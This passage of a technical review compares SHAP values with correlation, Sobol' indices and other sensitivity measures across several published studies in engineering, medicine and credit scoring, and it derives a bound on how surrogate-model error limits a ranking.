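Even the original 2.1% error is less impressive than it sounds. Together with the error in seconds, it implies a typical failure time of about 15,000 seconds, and any reasonable guess at such a large number has a small percentage error. The percentage doesn't show how much of the variation between runs the surrogate reproduced.

Joo and colleagues compared the SHAP ranking with standardised regression coefficients and partial rank correlations from an earlier analysis of the same accident. All three measures ranked the same input first, a setting that diverts gas around the core when a whole layer of the core is blocked. Diverting the gas reduces cooling, and this input's SHAP values were mostly negative, which means earlier failure. But only three inputs appeared in all three top tens. Three random lists of ten would share 0.4 inputs on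 average, so the overlap is probably not due to chance. The inputs that SHAP ranked third, fourth and fifth were each missing from at least one of the other two top tens.

Joo and colleagues believe that SHAP found interactions the other measures missed, and it may have. However, the surrogate learned from at most 100 real runs, and its 49 inputs form 1,176 pairs, so its strongest interaction could be real or an accident of the sample. Retraining the surrogate on random subsets of the runs would show whether the same pair still has the strongest interaction.

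### Where linear and SHAP rankings agree

In *Integrating Mechanistic Modeling and Machine Learning to Study CD4+/CD8+ CAR-T Cell Dynamics*, Varakunan, Stadt and Kohandel (2025) compared rank correlation, Sobol' indices and SHAP in a study of CAR-T therapy, which engineers a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. They described the treatment with differential equations and measured the total tumour burden over a year. The number of times the attacking cells double ranked first among the parameters, both by partial rank correlations from 300 samples and by Sobol' indices from 1,000 parameter sets.

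This parameter appears in the equations as an exponent on the base 2 and ranges from 4 to 12 in patients. Raising it from 4 to 12 multiplies the rate at which new attacking cells form by $2^8=256$. The relation is far from linear, but rank correlation still detected it.

Varakunan and colleagues then trained a neural network on simulated patients to predict who would respond to treatment. Its inputs were five influential parameters from the sensitivity analyses, with large random errors added to imitate poor measurements. On test cases from a set of 5,000 patients, the network was right 66.4% of the time, compared with 50.1% for guessing at the overall response rate and 62.3% for entering the noisy values directly into the equations. Varakunan and colleagues chose SHAP because it can reflect nonlinear effects and interactions, and to compare the network with the earlier analyses. SHAP also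 ranked the number of doublings first, but its order for the other four parameters didn't fully match the Sobol' order.

They conclude that the agreement strengthens confidence in the model's predictions. The agreement does suggest that the network learned the most important relation in the equations. But the simulated patients came from those same equations, so it is not evidence that the equations describe real patients. The differences lower in the ranking are hard to interpret because the SHAP values explain a predicted yes-or-no response based on noisy measurements, while the other analyses varied the exact parameters by up to 20% and measured tumour burden.

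A credit-scoring study is a closer comparison because both rankings concern the same target. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) used 87 features to predict defaults on loans from a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked the features once by the coefficients of a logistic regression with normalised inputs and once by SHAP values for XGBoost.

| Rank | Logistic regression coefficient | SHAP for XGBoost |
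|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credit score | Credit score |
| 2 | Loan amount | Loan amount |
| 3 | Debt-to-income ratio | Annual income |
| 4 | Annual income | Debt-to-income ratio |
| 5 | Applicant rents a home | Loan is for credit card debt |
| 6 | Loan is for credit card debt | Applicant rents a home |

Nine of the top ten features are the same. The coefficients measure linear effects, as Pearson correlations do, but they adjust for the other features.

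The two models' similar accuracy helps explain the agreement. The probability of giving a random defaulter a higher risk score than a random borrower who repaid was 0.669 for XGBoost and 0.665 for logistic regression. XGBoost evidently learned few useful nonlinear effects or interactions, so its SHAP values mostly reflected linear effects. An analyst can compare the models' accuracy before computing any SHAP values. If a flexible model is barely more accurate than a linear one, a SHAP ranking is unlikely to differ much from one based on linear effects, unless the inputs are strongly correlated.

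### Several versions of one input

Strongly correlated inputs caused feature rankings to disagree in a study of columns made of concrete-filled steel tubes. Wang, Ren and Kondo (2024), in *Interpretable domain knowledge enhanced machine learning framework on axial capacity prediction*, predicted the load such a column can bear, using 2,621 samples from experiments, simulations and earlier publications. They ranked 21 candidate features in three ways: by Pearson correlation with the load, by mean absolute SHAP value for an XGBoost model, and by the built-in importance of a random forest (an average of many decision trees).

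Five features were in the top ten of all three rankings: the column's nominal strength, the area of the steel, the diameter, and the volumes of steel and concrete. SHAP put the nominal strength, the steel area and the concrete volume in its top three. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences between the rankings mainly to the fact that correlation measures only linear relations. That can't be the whole explanation, because the random forest is also nonlinear, yet its top ten shared nine features with the correlation ranking and only six with the SHAP ranking.

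Duplicate features are a more likely cause. The perimeter of a round column is $\pi$ times its diameter, so the two have exactly the same Pearson correlation with the load. The total cross-sectional area also depends only on the diameter. All three features ranked highly by correlation, but only the diameter was in the top ten by SHAP. When a tree model can split on any of several interchangeable features, SHAP assigns importance to the ones the model happens to use.

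Wang and colleagues combined the three rankings to choose ten inputs for a neural network, hoping to avoid the weaknesses of any single method. The ten include the diameter, the perimeter and the total area, which are three versions of one measurement. The network still reached an $R^2$ of 0.998, so the duplication did little harm to its predictions, but it would make the marginal SHAP values for those inputs hard to interpret.

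Schwartz and colleagues instead use correlation in a three-step procedure to find duplicate features in a SHAP ranking. They warn that SHAP may split the credit between two correlated features, or give one a positive value and the other a negative value.

1. Compute the correlations among the 25 features with the highest SHAP ranking.
2. In each highly correlated pair, remove the lower-ranked feature, unless it is in the top ten.
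3. Repeat until 20 features remain.

These correlations are between pairs of features and don't involve the target. In the steel-tube study, the same rule would remove the perimeter, which has a correlation of 1 with the diameter and was not in SHAP's top ten.

The rule improved the loan predictions only slightly. Compared with using the top 20 features, it raised XGBoost's probability of ranking a defaulter above a repayer from 0.6641 to 0.6658. For a more transparent additive model, the probability rose from 0.6720 to 0.6725. These gains are too small to show that the rule improves accuracy in general. The rule's main benefit is a shorter list of features with less repetition, which matters because Schwartz and colleagues want models that bank regulators can follow. They also found that ten features gave roughly the same accuracy as the full set.

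### What SHAP adds for its computing time

With few inputs and plenty of runs, the choice of method depends more on the kind of answer the analyst needs. Davies, Quintanilla and colleagues, in *Global sensitivity analysis of blue hydrogen production*, studied a process that makes hydrogen from natural gas and captures the carbon dioxide with calcium oxide (calcium looping). They varied five inputs: the temperature and pressure of the main reactor, the temperature of the unit that regenerates the calcium oxide, and the amounts of steam and calcium oxide relative to gas. They cite an earlier study by Vo and others that used Pearson correlation to assess the inputs of a similar process.

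In one study, a neural network with two hidden layers, trained on data from 32,069 simulation runs, predicted five performance measures with a test $R^2$ of 0.9994. Computing Sobol' indices from the network took 0.5 seconds, while computing SHAP values for 500 cases took 384 seconds.

SHAP took longer partly because it produced an explanation for every case, at about 0.8 seconds each, instead of one set of indices for the whole dataset. Davies and colleagues consider the extra detail valuable. The Sobol' indices showed that calcium oxide and reactor temperature interact in their effect on the purity of the captured carbon dioxide, but not how they interact. The SHAP dependence plot showed that temperature matters mostly when there is little calcium oxide, and that its effect levels off as the amount of calcium oxide increases. The beeswarm plot showed that a low ratio of calcium oxide to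 gas sharply reduces performance.

SHAP added little for ranking the inputs, since both it and the Sobol' indices put calcium oxide first for all five outputs. The Morris method and the delta index put steam first for two of those outputs, methane conversion and energy efficiency. The Morris method averages the size of the change in output when one input moves by a fixed step, while the delta index compares whole output distributions. All four measures were applied to the same network, so the disagreement came from how each defines importance.

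The Sobol' indices could have been computed without the network. The original simulation took about a quarter of a second per run, so the roughly 12,000 runs needed for the indices would have taken less than an hour. The existing simulation runs also covered nearly all the combinations of eight values for each of the five inputs. An analyst could avoid surrogate error by estimating the first-order indices directly from those runs, averaging the output at each value of an input.

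Davies and colleagues mention a study that reduced SHAP's computing time from 400 seconds to 0.29 seconds by first grouping the data with K-means clustering. SHAP values computed this way need checking, because Hwang and colleagues found that cluster centres gave stable values that differed from those computed with the full data.

### Test functions with a known ranking

None of these applied studies had a correct ranking to check against, so agreement between methods was the main evidence. Artificial functions provide a stricter test. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, compared SHAP and Sobol' indices with measures based on how the output changes as one input varies. One of their functions is

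$$y=\begin{cases}0.2x_1-5x_2 & x_3\le 0\\ 0.2x_1+5x_2 & x_3>0,\end{cases}$$

where the inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The input $x_2$ has a strong effect whose direction depends on $x_3$, while $x_1$ has a weak effect.

An individual conditional expectation curve shows how the output for one case changes as one input varies and the others stay fixed. For $x_2$, half of these curves rise and half fall, so their average, the partial dependence plot, is flat. A measure based on the average curve therefore misses $x_2$. Palar and colleagues propose calculating the standard deviation of each curve, then averaging the results. The table compares both approaches with the other measures. The Pearson correlations and the last row follow from the formula for $y$.

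| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread of the average curve | 0.116 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Average spread of individual curves | 0.116 | 2.908 | 2.505 |
| Total Sobol' index | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, as published | 0.552 | 1.750 | 0.750 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, exact | 0.10 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Correlation ranks the least important input first, whereas Palar and colleagues report that SHAP ranks it last. However, their SHAP values do not match a hand calculation. Knowing only $x_2$ or only $x_3$ leaves the expected output unchanged, and knowing both changes it by $5x_2$ or $-5x_2$. SHAP assigns each input half of this change, so $x_2$ and $x_3$ must have the same mean absolute SHAP value, 1.25. The published values are 1.750 and 0.750, and a reader who could not check them by hand might have taken the difference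 to be real.

Correlation does much better on another of their functions,

$$f(x)=10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)+20(x_3-0.5)^2+10x_4-5x_5,$$

with independent inputs between 0 and 1. The correlations are 0.59 for $x_4$, 0.40 for $x_1$ and $x_2$, −0.30 for $x_5$ and 0 for $x_3$. SHAP and the Sobol' indices also rank $x_4$ first, followed by $x_1$ and $x_2$. Correlation's only serious mistake is to miss the U-shaped effect of $x_3$, which accounts for 9% of the variance.

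In *Assessing the Fidelity of Explanations with Global Sensitivity Analysis*, Smith, Acquesta and colleagues also used artificial models with exact Shapley values, and scored each explanation by how close its importance values came to the exact ones. Their experiments suggest that failing to capture interactions reduces accuracy more than correlated inputs do. They attribute this to explanation methods that assume a linear relation in order to compute expectations directly instead of by sampling. This shortcut is optional in SHAP, so the result is a reason to average over real background rows, not to prefer correlation.

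### How surrogate error limits a ranking

SHAP values computed from a surrogate describe the surrogate, so they describe the simulation only as far as the two agree. Palar and colleagues make this point and interpret a surrogate only if its test $R^2$ is above 0.95. Their polynomial surrogate for the load on a wind turbine's tower reached 0.97 after training on 2,000 samples, and another for the drag on an aircraft wing section reached 0.994 after training on 6,000.

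It is possible to calculate how much a ranking can change at a given $R^2$. SHAP values are linear in the model, so the simulation's SHAP values equal the surrogate's plus the SHAP values of the error. If the inputs are independent, the variance of any input's SHAP values for the error can't exceed the variance of the error itself. The surrogate's mean absolute SHAP for an input therefore differs from the simulation's by at most

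$$\sqrt{1-R^2}\;\sigma_Y,$$

where $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of the simulation's output. This assumes exact SHAP values and an $R^2$ measured over the same distribution of inputs.

| Surrogate | $R^2$ | Largest possible error in mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen process | 0.9994 | 0.02 $\sigma_Y$ |
| Wing section | 0.994 | 0.08 $\sigma_Y$ |
| Wind turbine | 0.97 | 0.17 $\sigma_Y$ |
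| Minimum set by Palar and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.22 $\sigma_Y$ |

The actual error is usually smaller, but it can come close to this limit. If a normally distributed input has a purely linear effect that accounts for 3% of the simulation's variance, its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.14 $\sigma_Y$. A surrogate could ignore this input and still have an $R^2$ of 0.97. A high $R^2$ therefore supports conclusions about the leading inputs more than about the weak ones.

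The limit is less reliable for the wing sections because their inputs are probably not independent. Eight of the nine inputs describe the shapes of 510 real wing sections, and designers don't choose the parts of a wing's shape independently. The dataset also contains each shape at up to 13 angles. If Palar and colleagues didn't keep all the rows for a shape together when they set aside test data, the surrogate was trained on most of the test shapes at other angles, and an $R^2$ of 0.994 could overstate its accuracy for a new shape.

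Sensitivity measures can disagree even when applied to the same surrogate, so a more accurate surrogate, or even a perfect one, would not necessarily make them agree. For the wind turbine, all the measures ranked wind speed first. SHAP gave wave height about twice the importance of wind direction, while the measures based on curves gave wind direction slightly more importance than wave height.

The most direct way to check a surrogate-based ranking is to rerun the simulation with the top-ranked inputs fixed and all the others changed at once. If the output changes a lot, the ranking has missed an important input or interaction. For the severe-accident study, even 20 such runs would test the SHAP ranking better than 200 artificial ones.
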